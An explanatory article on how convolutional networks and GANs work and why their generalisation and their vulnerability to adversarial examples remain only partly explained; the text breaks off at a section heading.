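# Why deep convolutional networks and generative adversarial networks achieve results their researchers cannot fully explain

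## Convolutional networks, GANs and what explaining them would mean

A convolutional network processes an image, or some other grid of numbers, by applying layers of small learned filters that slide across the grid. Its output is usually a label, such as "dog", "tumour" or "stop sign". A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes images instead. It is a pair of networks that train against each other until one can turn random numbers into a realistic picture. Both belong to deep learning, the branch of machine learning in which many layers of simple arithmetic turn an input into an output, and the numbers used in that arithmetic are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer.

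Convolutional networks were already recognising written characters in the 1990s, as Dumoulin and Visin note in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016). They came into wide use in 2012, when one beat the best existing results in the ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into categories. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the GAN two years later. The mechanics of these networks are not complicated, and the people who build them can measure their performance precisely. But they can explain that performance only in part, and which part is missing depends on the question being asked.

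### From pixels to scores

A grey picture is a grid of brightness values, and a colour picture is three such grids, for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and stores the sum. Then it moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the calculation. This operation is called convolution. The resulting grid of sums, called a feature map, shows where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly.

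Here is the whole procedure for a picture of 4×4 pixels that shows a bright vertical bar on a dark ground.

```
image          filter         feature map    after ReLU    after pooling

0  2  2  0     -1  0  1        6  -6          6  0          6
0  2  2  0     -1  0  1        4  -4          4  0
0  2  2  0     -1  0  1
0  0  0  0
```

With the filter in the top left corner, the first row gives (−1×0) + (0×2) + (1×2) = 2. The next two rows also give 2, so the first entry in the feature map is 6. One step to the right, the bright pixels lie under the −1s and the sum is −6. The filter therefore gives positive values where dark turns to bright from left to right, and negative values where bright turns to dark. The lower entries are weaker because the bar stops before the last row.

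The network then applies a nonlinearity, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, explains that without nonlinearity there would be no need for layers. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so a hundred purely linear layers could do no more than one.

Pooling then shrinks the map. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, here the 6. The map still records that the picture contains a left-hand edge but loses its exact position, which makes the network tolerant of small shifts. Pooling also helps later layers cover more of the picture. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), each output after L layers of K×K filters depends on a patch 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide. Ten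 layers of 3×3 filters cover only 21 pixels across, a very small part of a photograph, so networks shrink their maps between layers.

A real layer applies dozens or hundreds of filters at once, and the next layer takes the resulting stack of feature maps as its input. According to a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer typically detects edges, and later layers detect small arrangements of edges, then parts of familiar objects, then whole objects. The network then combines the last feature maps into one score per category. The review gives the example of a photograph of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog. The network's score for "Samoyed" was 16, against 5.7 for "papillon", 2.7 for "Pomeranian" and 0.4 for "white wolf".

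### Counting the weights

The filter in the small example has nine weights. A fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each pair of input and output, would need 16 × 4 = 64 weights to turn the same 16 pixels into four numbers. Dumoulin and Visin show how the two are related by writing the convolution as a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Of its 64 entries, 28 are zero, because pixels outside the filter contribute nothing to the sum, and the other 36 are the same nine weights, each appearing four times.

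The gap is much larger at a more realistic size. Li and colleagues describe a layer that applies ten 5×5 filters to a colour image of 32×32 pixels. Each filter spans the three colour grids, so it has 75 weights plus one added constant, and the ten filters have 760 adjustable numbers in total. The layer produces 10,240 outputs using 768,000 multiplications and additions. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need 3,072 × 10,240 weights, or about 31.5 million.

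The saving limits what a convolutional layer can do. The layer can use only local information, and it responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, describes these limits as an inductive bias, meaning a learning system's preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Both assumptions are mostly right for photographs. A dog's ear takes up a small patch of the picture, and it is still an ear in the opposite corner.

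### Training

A person chose the edge filter above. In a real network the weights start as random numbers and training changes them. LeCun and colleagues liken the weights to knobs, of which a typical system in 2015 might have had hundreds of millions. The program runs a few labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right ones, and works out for each knob whether a tiny turn would raise or lower the error, and by how much. That list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

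new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The program then takes another handful of images and repeats the step, often many thousands of times. This method is called stochastic gradient descent because each handful of images gives only a noisy estimate of the slope over the full dataset. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all the slopes in a single pass from the output back to the input.

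A network can achieve a low error on its training data simply by memorising the answers, so researchers measure its error on a test set of images that were not used in training. Generalisation means performing well on such unseen data.

### Two networks with opposed goals

A GAN consists of two such networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real photograph or one from the generator, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two. It first adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the scores of real images and lower those of generated ones. It then holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the scores of generated images. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), in which Goodfellow's group presented the idea, likens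 the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

The counterfeiter analogy understates how much information the generator gets from the discriminator. A counterfeiter finds out only whether a note passed. Because the discriminator is a neural network, backpropagation can calculate how each pixel of the fake affects its output, and from that, which direction to adjust each of the generator's weights. The generator can therefore learn to imitate photographs without ever receiving one as input.

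The 2014 paper presents the idea for fully connected networks, but the generator and the discriminator can also be convolutional. A generator has to turn a few numbers into many, so a convolutional one uses what Dumoulin and Visin call a transposed convolution. In the small example above, this would turn the four numbers of the feature map into a grid of sixteen.

The labels on a classifier's dog photographs don't change during training, so a falling error means progress. In a GAN, each network's task changes whenever the other improves, so a falling error may not mean progress, and this causes much trouble later. Ideally, training ends with images so good that the discriminator can only guess which are real, but whether it reaches that point is a mathematical question.

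### Where both kinds of network are used now

Neither kind of network leads its field as it once did. Li and colleagues date the dominance of convolutional networks in computer vision to roughly 2012–2020, and write that transformers have taken over since. A transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them, starting in the first layer. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, also report that transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids that keep convolutional filters. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes convolutional networks as very common in the field.

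Much of the difference depends on how much training data is available. A transformer has to learn from examples what is built into a convolutional network's design. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons, in which convolutional networks do better with limited training data and transformers commonly do better when data are plentiful. Medical researchers are often short of data. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), on leukaemia detection, reports that comparative studies consistently find that convolutional networks beat compact transformers on small and medium-sized medical datasets.

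Astronomers also use convolutional networks. *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (Gandhi, Mahabal and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one, a classifier built for the alert system of NASA's Roman Space Telescope. The system subtracts an old image of the sky from a new one and searches the difference for supernovae and other changes. Most of what it finds is spurious. In simulated images, one standard detection program produced close to 400 spurious detections for every real one. The classifier passes cutouts of 64×64 pixels through three convolutional layers with ReLU and max pooling. It processes each cutout in four orientations and averages the results, because a supernova can appear in any orientation. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor.

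Diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, have largely replaced GANs in image generation. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, calls diffusion the driving force behind today's best systems. The many steps make diffusion slow, and researchers now use adversarial training to speed it up. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, further trained an existing diffusion model against a discriminator. It could then generate two-second clips at 1280×720 pixels in real time, in a single step. Feng, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *One-Forcing*, started from a method that produced blurred one-step videos and added a discriminator trained on real videos to restore fine detail. *AAD-1* (2026) calls this kind of adversarial training a leading approach to one-step generation.

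*Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026) credits diffusion with avoiding the delicate tuning of adversarial training and the risk of mode collapse, the GAN failure in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data. However, it also uses a discriminator, as GANs do, to make its diffusion model fast.

### What an explanation would have to explain

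An engineer can record every weight, intermediate value and update in these networks, and can repeat the training with one thing changed. Few scientists have such access to what they study. The common label "black box" is therefore not literally accurate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) states that "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." The paper identifies complexity as the central difficulty, because a vast number of quantities interact nonlinearly and the data that shape them have no simple description either.

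Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording made a similar point in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. After training, the full list of weights is also available. Even with this complete description, neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

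Two experiments from November 2026 show how much a very capable language model can work out about a network from a complete list of its weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the language model Astra received about 17,000 raw weights from small networks for simple games such as Whac-A-Mole, with no tools and no way to run the networks. It reliably reconstructed the layout of the games but missed mechanics such as which action whacks a mole. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found similar limits with a small convolutional network. The language model read off local statistics with few errors and could estimate the number of training steps from them, but it relied on prior knowledge of datasets and designs to interpret the weights. The networks in both experiments were tiny by present standards.

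*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a modest standard for an explanation. It should describe a network more compactly than a full list of its weights and activity values, and further experiments should confirm it. Lillicrap and Kording had a harder test in mind. They argued that a really useful language for describing networks would let a programmer write a good image recogniser directly, without training it.

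Even with a standard agreed, "we cannot explain it" runs together at least five questions.

1. Why does training succeed? Gradient descent only ever looks at the local slope. In the late 1990s researchers commonly expected it to get stuck in poor local minima, settings that no small change improves but that are still bad. LeCun and colleagues report that with large networks this is rarely a problem, and that training nearly always reaches solutions of similar quality. For a GAN the question is harder, since two networks keep changing each other's task.

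2. Why does the result generalise? Many settings of the weights can fit the same training images, and some of them would fail on every new one. Classical theory guarantees less than networks deliver, as Simon and colleagues note.

3. What does the trained network compute? An answer would name the features, the properties of the input that the network represents internally, and would say how later layers combine them. "Edges, then parts, then objects" is the beginning of one, but it leaves out nearly everything that separates a Samoyed from a white wolf.

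4. Why did it give this output for this input? Someone may want to know why one particular photograph scored 16 for "Samoyed", and whether the dog or the snow behind it was responsible. A doctor with a single scan to judge is in the same position.

5. Why does a thing it designed work? Here the puzzle lies outside the network. A program may propose a move in Go or a layout for a radio chip that wins or performs well, while experts cannot see why it should.

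An answer to one of these questions may not help with another. A theory that predicted a network's test error to two decimal places would not help the doctor with the scan. A full layer-by-layer account of how a Go program selected a move might still not tell a player why the move is good. Conversely, an engineer can build the strange chip, measure it and perhaps work out its physics without knowing anything about the network that designed it.

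## From 2012: why networks able to memorise their data generalise instead

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. Entrants had about 1.3 million labelled photographs to learn from and 1,000 categories to choose between. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among the program's top five guesses. AlexNet got 16.4% of the test photographs wrong and the runner-up 26.1%, according to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013).

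Zeiler and Fergus attributed the revival of these networks to larger labelled datasets, fast graphics processors and better ways to limit overfitting. These advances explain why people could now train such networks, but not why the trained networks did so well. Zeiler and Fergus admitted that there was "no clear understanding" of this, and that without one, finding better designs was a matter of trial and error. In response, they developed a method for visualising what the inner layers respond to. Theorists took up the more basic question of why a network this flexible should work on photographs it had never seen.

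### What statistics led people to expect

A model with enough freedom can overfit, fitting every point in its training data, including the wrong ones, and predicting poorly everywhere else. The standard advice was therefore to keep the model small relative to the data, penalise complexity and distrust a perfect fit. Deep learning practitioners ignore all of this advice, as the doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out. Their networks can have millions more weights than training examples, they commonly keep training after the training error reaches zero, and larger networks tend to do better.

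The classical worry has an exact form. Suppose a program picks one rule from a list of N candidates after seeing n labelled examples. For a single rule fixed in advance, the chance of it looking much better on the examples than it really is shrinks exponentially as n grows. But N rules give N chances of such a fluke, so the guarantee weakens as the list gets longer. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out a general bound of this kind. In the simplest case, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies:

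true error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With 50,000 examples, a million candidate rules and δ = 0.05, ln N is 13.8, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, and the square root of 16.8/100,000 is 0.013. With 95% confidence, a rule that makes no mistakes in training has a true error of at most 1.3%.

A modest convolutional network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power 52,780,864 possible settings. If the list contains all of them, ln N is about 36.6 million and the guarantee becomes an error of at most 1,913%. Storing each weight in a single bit would lower that only to 338%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%.

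A vacuous bound does not show that the network will fail. The count might also have been unfair, because the convolutional design, the training procedure and the usual precautions against overfitting may have confined these networks to a small, well-behaved part of that enormous list. If so, a network should have trouble fitting data with no pattern.

### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tried this. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that a horse might be marked "truck". They changed nothing else about the network or the training. Because the labels no longer had any relation to the images, they expected training to stall or slow down badly. Training took only a small constant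 factor longer, and the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
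| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

These figures are for training without any explicit precautions against overfitting. All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

The group then corrupted the images instead of the labels. They scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, then scrambled each image differently, then replaced the images with pure noise. The convolutional network still fitted its training set, even though its filters are designed for the local patterns that scrambling destroys. In another series of experiments, they randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly whatever the share of random labels, but as that share grew, test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing. A network could thus memorise the wrong labels and still learn the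 patterns in the correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues got much the same result on a larger scale with ImageNet. They trained Inception V3, a much larger convolutional network, on more than a million photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories, without adjusting any training settings for the task. It reached 95.2% accuracy on the training data and 0.11% on the test data, about what guessing would give.

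That left regularisation, the precautions against memorisation. The experiments tested data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as crops; weight decay, which penalises large weights; and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. On ImageNet with the true labels, Inception V3 scored 77.84% on the test images with all three, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 59.80% with none. The last figure is a substantial drop, but it is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, removing augmentation and weight decay lowered the small Inception network's score by only about three points. Regularisation also didn't reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. Only the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels when weight decay was used.

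These results also make more refined versions of the classical bound uninformative. Rademacher complexity, for example, replaces the count of candidate rules with a measure of how well the best of them can match random labels of +1 and −1. A low value guarantees good generalisation, but the value for networks that fit random labels perfectly is close to 1, its maximum, so it guarantees nothing. The same problem affects any measure that depends only on the network's design and training procedure. The small Inception network scored 86% on test images after training on true labels and 10% after training on random ones. Such a measure is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

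Zhang's group also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few weights. A network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels to n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which the group cropped to 28×28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights. The small Inception network in their experiments had sixteen times as many.

All four networks in the table could memorise the training set and had roughly similar numbers of weights, yet the better convolutional network scored more than 33 points higher on real test images than the fully connected ones. Capacity cannot explain that gap. Something else must have led each network to one of the many solutions that fitted its data, and led the convolutional networks to solutions that generalised better.

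### More weights, then less error

The first major reply revised the textbook curve of test error against model size. In the classical picture, test error falls as a model grows, because the model captures more of the pattern, and then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 work described in Communications of the ACM, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the curve to larger models. They found that test error peaks sharply when a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. They called the whole curve double descent.

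Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported the same shape in modern deep networks that year. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes an experiment with ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images, 15% of them deliberately mislabelled. Test error fell, rose and fell again as the network grew. It could also do this during the training of a single network.

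A linear model shows where the peak comes from. With 100 examples and 100 weights, there is usually exactly one setting of the weights that fits perfectly. If some labels are wrong, that setting must fit them too, however much this distorts it. With 1,000 weights, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and training may find one that is less distorted. By the same reasoning, more data can make a model's predictions worse, an effect Nakkiran examined in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). A model with 1,000 weights is well past the peak when trained on 100 examples, but adding 900 more puts it at the peak.

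The peak is easy to avoid in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent is largely irrelevant to practitioners. The curve depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters, and it should not appear under common training methods such as early stopping. It generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers. But the same paper credits double descent with prompting a broad rethink of deep learning's principles, and theorists still study it, as in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (November 2026).

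Double descent shows that extra weights need not harm generalisation, but it does not explain why training finds a smooth solution when erratic ones fit the training data equally well.

### What gradient descent prefers

One candidate explanation is gradient descent itself. Zhang's group again used a linear model to show how it could favour some solutions over others. Suppose there is one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and the right answer 5. The model has two weights, and any pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits exactly, including (5, 0) and (−15, 10). Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) can move only along the direction (1, 2), because every slope it computes is a multiple of the inputs. It therefore stops at (1, 2), the solution whose squared weights have the lowest sum, even though the training included no penalty for large weights. This is an example of implicit bias, an inductive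 bias that comes from the training procedure.

Soudry and colleagues proved a similar theorem for classification. When a straight boundary can separate two groups of examples, gradient descent converges to the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side.

The size of the solutions that gradient descent finds is a poor guide to which will generalise better, even in a linear model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by computing the smallest solution that fit the training data exactly. It misread only 1.2% of the test digits. When they first passed the images through a standard set of edge-detecting filters, the error halved to 0.6%, but the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. For deep networks, Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told Communications of the ACM that attempts to identify the bias that leads gradient descent to solutions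 that generalise had failed so far, and that what researchers were looking for might not exist.

### Guessing instead of training

Another possibility is that gradient descent does nothing special, and most of the weight settings that fit real data generalise. The preference for simple functions would then come from the architecture. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, because it concerns how much of the space of possible weights the good solutions take up.

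In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can fit its training data and still generalise badly. They deliberately trained a small network to fit 11 examples while getting five test examples wrong. To find out how common such solutions are, they replaced gradient descent with a "guess and check" procedure, which tries new sets of random weights until the network fits the training set. If a network found this way generalises, an optimiser can't be the cause. With very small training sets, methods that don't use gradients reached test accuracy comparable to that of gradient descent.

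The training sets have to be tiny because guessing takes so many attempts. A network that chose between two labels at random would label 16 images correctly once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each further image would double that number.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, and used each method to collect 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly. With the starting weights that Chiang's group had used, test accuracy was almost the same, at 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guessing. But those starting weights were unusually large. Large weights produce large outputs, so as soon as the network classified all 16 images correctly, its loss was close to zero, the gradients nearly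 vanished and training effectively stopped. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guessing did not change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number does not change the network's decisions.

These results partly support both sides. Random networks that fitted 16 images scored nearly 83%, where chance would give 50%, so the architecture alone supplied much of the generalisation. Gradient descent added more than 13 points. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from randomly guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly, it still improved nearly all of them, so the best solutions must be a small minority of those that fit.

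Widening the network improved the results of gradient descent but made almost no difference to those of guess and check. The extra weights therefore did no harm, and on this evidence the benefit of width, which double descent describes, comes from the optimiser. Extra depth worsened the results of guess and check, and either worsened those of gradient descent or left them unchanged. Peleg and Hein warn against extending the finding about depth to larger training sets, where deep networks are known to do well. The experiments covered only two-class tasks with a few dozen training images at most, and guess and check is not feasible on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

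Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) avoided that limit in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* by proving results about a simpler model, matrix factorisation. Here the "network" is a chain of matrices multiplied together, and the task is to reconstruct a hidden matrix of simple structure from too few measurements. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the chain gets wider, until it does no better than a random network that ignores the data. Gradient descent is known to succeed on the same problem, so here at least it is necessary. They also proved that, under somewhat narrower conditions, guessing improves with depth until it is perfect. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth in their experiments, and the disagreement is unresolved.

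### Deep lifts

In October 2026 the volume hypothesis got its strongest theoretical support so far. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) analysed a learner that picks at random from all the weight settings with which a large ReLU network fits the training data. They call it the dumbest possible learner, and they proved that the network it picks generalises if a small network could have explained the data.

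Let the large network have D layers of W neurons, with every weight between −M and M, and let the small one have d layers of w neurons. There are n training examples. An output counts as an error if it misses the right value by more than a chosen tolerance. With high probability, the error rate of the randomly chosen network on new data is at most of the order of

wdWD / n

leaving out logarithms and constants.

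The proof compares two volumes. The first is the volume of large networks that behave like the small one. If the large network has W = 100 neurons per layer and the small one has w = 5, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights between two successive layers of the large network. For five neurons in each layer to reproduce the small network, the 25 weights that connect them must stay close to the small network's values. The 475 weights from these five neurons to the 95 spare ones must stay close to zero. If the added constants of the spare neurons are also strongly negative, ReLU sets all 95 outputs to zero. The other 9,500 weights start from spare neurons, so they multiply only zeros and can take any value.

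So a large network can imitate the small one with only about wW = 500 constrained weights per layer, plus 100 constrained constants, or roughly wWD constraints in total. If the small network has fewer layers, the spare layers pass its values along unchanged. If each constraint shrinks the available space by a factor q, these settings make up at least about q^(−wWD) of all weight settings. Madhow and Wang call the resulting networks deep lifts.

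The second volume is the share of settings taken up by bad networks that fit the data by luck. A network with a true error rate of t or more gets any one example right with probability at most 1 − t, and all n right with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−tn). On average, these networks therefore take up at most a share e^(−tn) of all settings. They become negligible beside the imitators once tn exceeds wWD × ln q, or equivalently once t exceeds wWD × ln q / n. The remaining factor d is inside ln q, because small deviations can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network needs a closer copy.

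Suppose a network with 5 neurons in each of 2 layers can explain the data, the large network has 100 neurons in each of 10 layers, and there are a million examples. Then wdWD/n = (5 × 2 × 100 × 10)/1,000,000 = 1%. Making the large network ten times wider gives it about a hundred times as many weights but raises the figure only to 10%. This is why choosing too large a network does relatively little harm.

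The 1% illustrates how the bound scales and is not a guarantee. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights no larger than 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, keeping the logarithm raises it to about 28%. The full theorem multiplies that by a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. A useful guarantee for this network would need far more than a million examples.

The theorem also applies to fully connected networks, not convolutional ones. In the basic version, every training label must be right, and the small network must match the true answer closely on every possible input. An extension allows m corrupted labels and gives a rate of W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed fraction ε of labels is wrong, the theorem's bound on the error cannot fall below roughly W × ε, which is 100% for a network 100 neurons wide with 1% of labels wrong. Zhang's networks coped with much more noise than that. Madhow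 and Wang acknowledge that no one can run the learner. They chose it because any generalisation it achieves must come from the architecture.

The proof does not contradict the matrix factorisation result. It depends on ReLU switching off the spare neurons, whereas Alexander's theorem on width covers activations that are symmetric about zero, including the case of no activation function. The proof assumes that a small network can reproduce the labels, but does not explain why this should be true for photographs of dogs and trucks. Later theory takes up that question under the name of compositional sparsity.

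### Whether a mystery remains

Wilson thinks understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because statisticians already had the tools. The classical bound fails for large networks only because it treats every rule on the list alike. If each rule h instead gets its own share P(h) of a total of 1, fixed before anyone sees the data, the bound still holds with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln N. The list can then be infinite, and the bound is tighter when the rule that training arrives at has a larger share.

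A natural choice is to give larger shares to rules with shorter descriptions. In practice, researchers train a network, compress it and measure the size of the file. Suppose a network still fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images after being compressed to 1,000 bytes. The bound then guarantees an error of at most about 24%, whereas counting all possible settings gave 1,913%. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that used this type of bound to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for an actual network with millions of weights.

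This approach also accounts for the random-label result. A network that has memorised random labels can reproduce them from the images, so its compressed file must contain at least as much information as the labels. For 50,000 random choices among ten categories, that is about 166,000 bits, which puts the bound on the error rate above 100%. The guarantee therefore disappears when the network fails to generalise, as Zhang's group had said a good measure should.

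Wilson also argues that none of the strange behaviour is peculiar to neural networks. He fits data with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that increases with the power of x. The polynomial returns a line when the data points lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. He calls this preference for lower powers a soft inductive bias because it rules nothing out. Gaussian processes, a much older statistical method, reproduce the results of the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. He notes that double descent was in the physics literature by 1989.

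Wilson argues persuasively that a network's ability to memorise does not conflict with its success on new data, and that there are bounds that hold for both. His argument about gradient descent is less convincing. He holds that its biases help but are not needed for respectable generalisation, and relies partly on the guess-and-check results of Chiang and colleagues, which look much weaker after Peleg and Hein's correction.

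Other researchers want a fuller explanation than Wilson's bounds provide. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concluded that no satisfactory account had appeared, despite all the effort since Zhang's experiments. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, then at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that the problem was to find a middle ground. Testing a network on held-out images gives a precise figure but no explanation, while theories that ignore the details of the data are too general to explain what happens in practice. A compression bound lies between the two. It certifies a particular network after training, using a measured file size, but an engineer cannot use it to predict that training will produce a compressible network, or to explain why.

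Wilson largely concedes this. Larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones, and he calls the reason a fascinating open question. He also lists properties that do seem special to neural networks. One is mode connectivity. When the same network is trained twice from different random weights, a simple path usually joins the two solutions. Training error stays near zero along that path, although the networks on it make different predictions. Another is that neural networks learn their own features, whereas most older methods use features fixed in advance. Wilson says it is not entirely clear why neural networks do this so efficiently. Boaz Barak of Harvard likewise told Communications of the ACM that an explanation of deep learning's success would have to include how networks learn features from data.

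Barak's second reservation was that every bound and theorem above assumes new examples come from the same source as the training examples, which he said is not how real datasets work. A network can fully meet the guarantee by relying on a pattern that appears in both the training and test photographs but not in photographs from a different camera.

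## From 2013: patterns classifiers use that people do not see

A high test score does not show which patterns a network uses. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that pixel changes too small for people to see could change a network's answer. They started with images the network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. The search uses slopes, as training does, but changes the image instead of the weights.

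"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) showed that AlexNet would classify a random selection of photographs as ostriches after changes too small for people to see. Over 64 images, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied.

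Random changes cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones. When random noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, the classifier still got about half of them right, but it misclassified every digit after adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large. An adversarial change can also be large but confined to one spot. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers at Kyushu University found that altering a single pixel could make a classifier label a taxi as a dog.

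Many adversarial examples transferred from one network to another, even when the two had trained on separate halves of the data. Szegedy's group had expected each network to have its own weak points, since each starts from different random weights. In one test, a smaller network misclassified 20% of the digits altered to fool a larger one, but none of the digits altered with random noise 1.5 times as large. So the networks shared some of whatever the changes exploited.

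### Many small changes that add up

One early guess was that deep networks are so nonlinear that their answers jump about unpredictably between training examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite: the networks are too linear. Consider a score that is just a weighted sum of the inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every change then raises the score, so if there are n weights with an average size of m, the total increase is ε × m × n.

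A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per input, the shift is

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5

The 0.007 comes from Goodfellow's demonstration on an ImageNet network, where it corresponded to the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit image can store. A shift of 10.5 is large, since the Samoyed in LeCun's example beat the next-best category by 10.3. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the effects would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03.

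Designers keep real networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed a quick attack called the fast gradient sign method. It uses one pass of backpropagation to find whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the error, then changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises it. With a fairly large ε, a convolutional network misclassified 87% of the altered CIFAR-10 test images.

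*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Goodfellow's arithmetic still shows how tiny changes can add up, and his attack works, but a deep network is not simply a linear model near each image.

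The arithmetic also doesn't explain why the weights point in the direction they do. The weights might be accidents of training or might respond to something in the photographs.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

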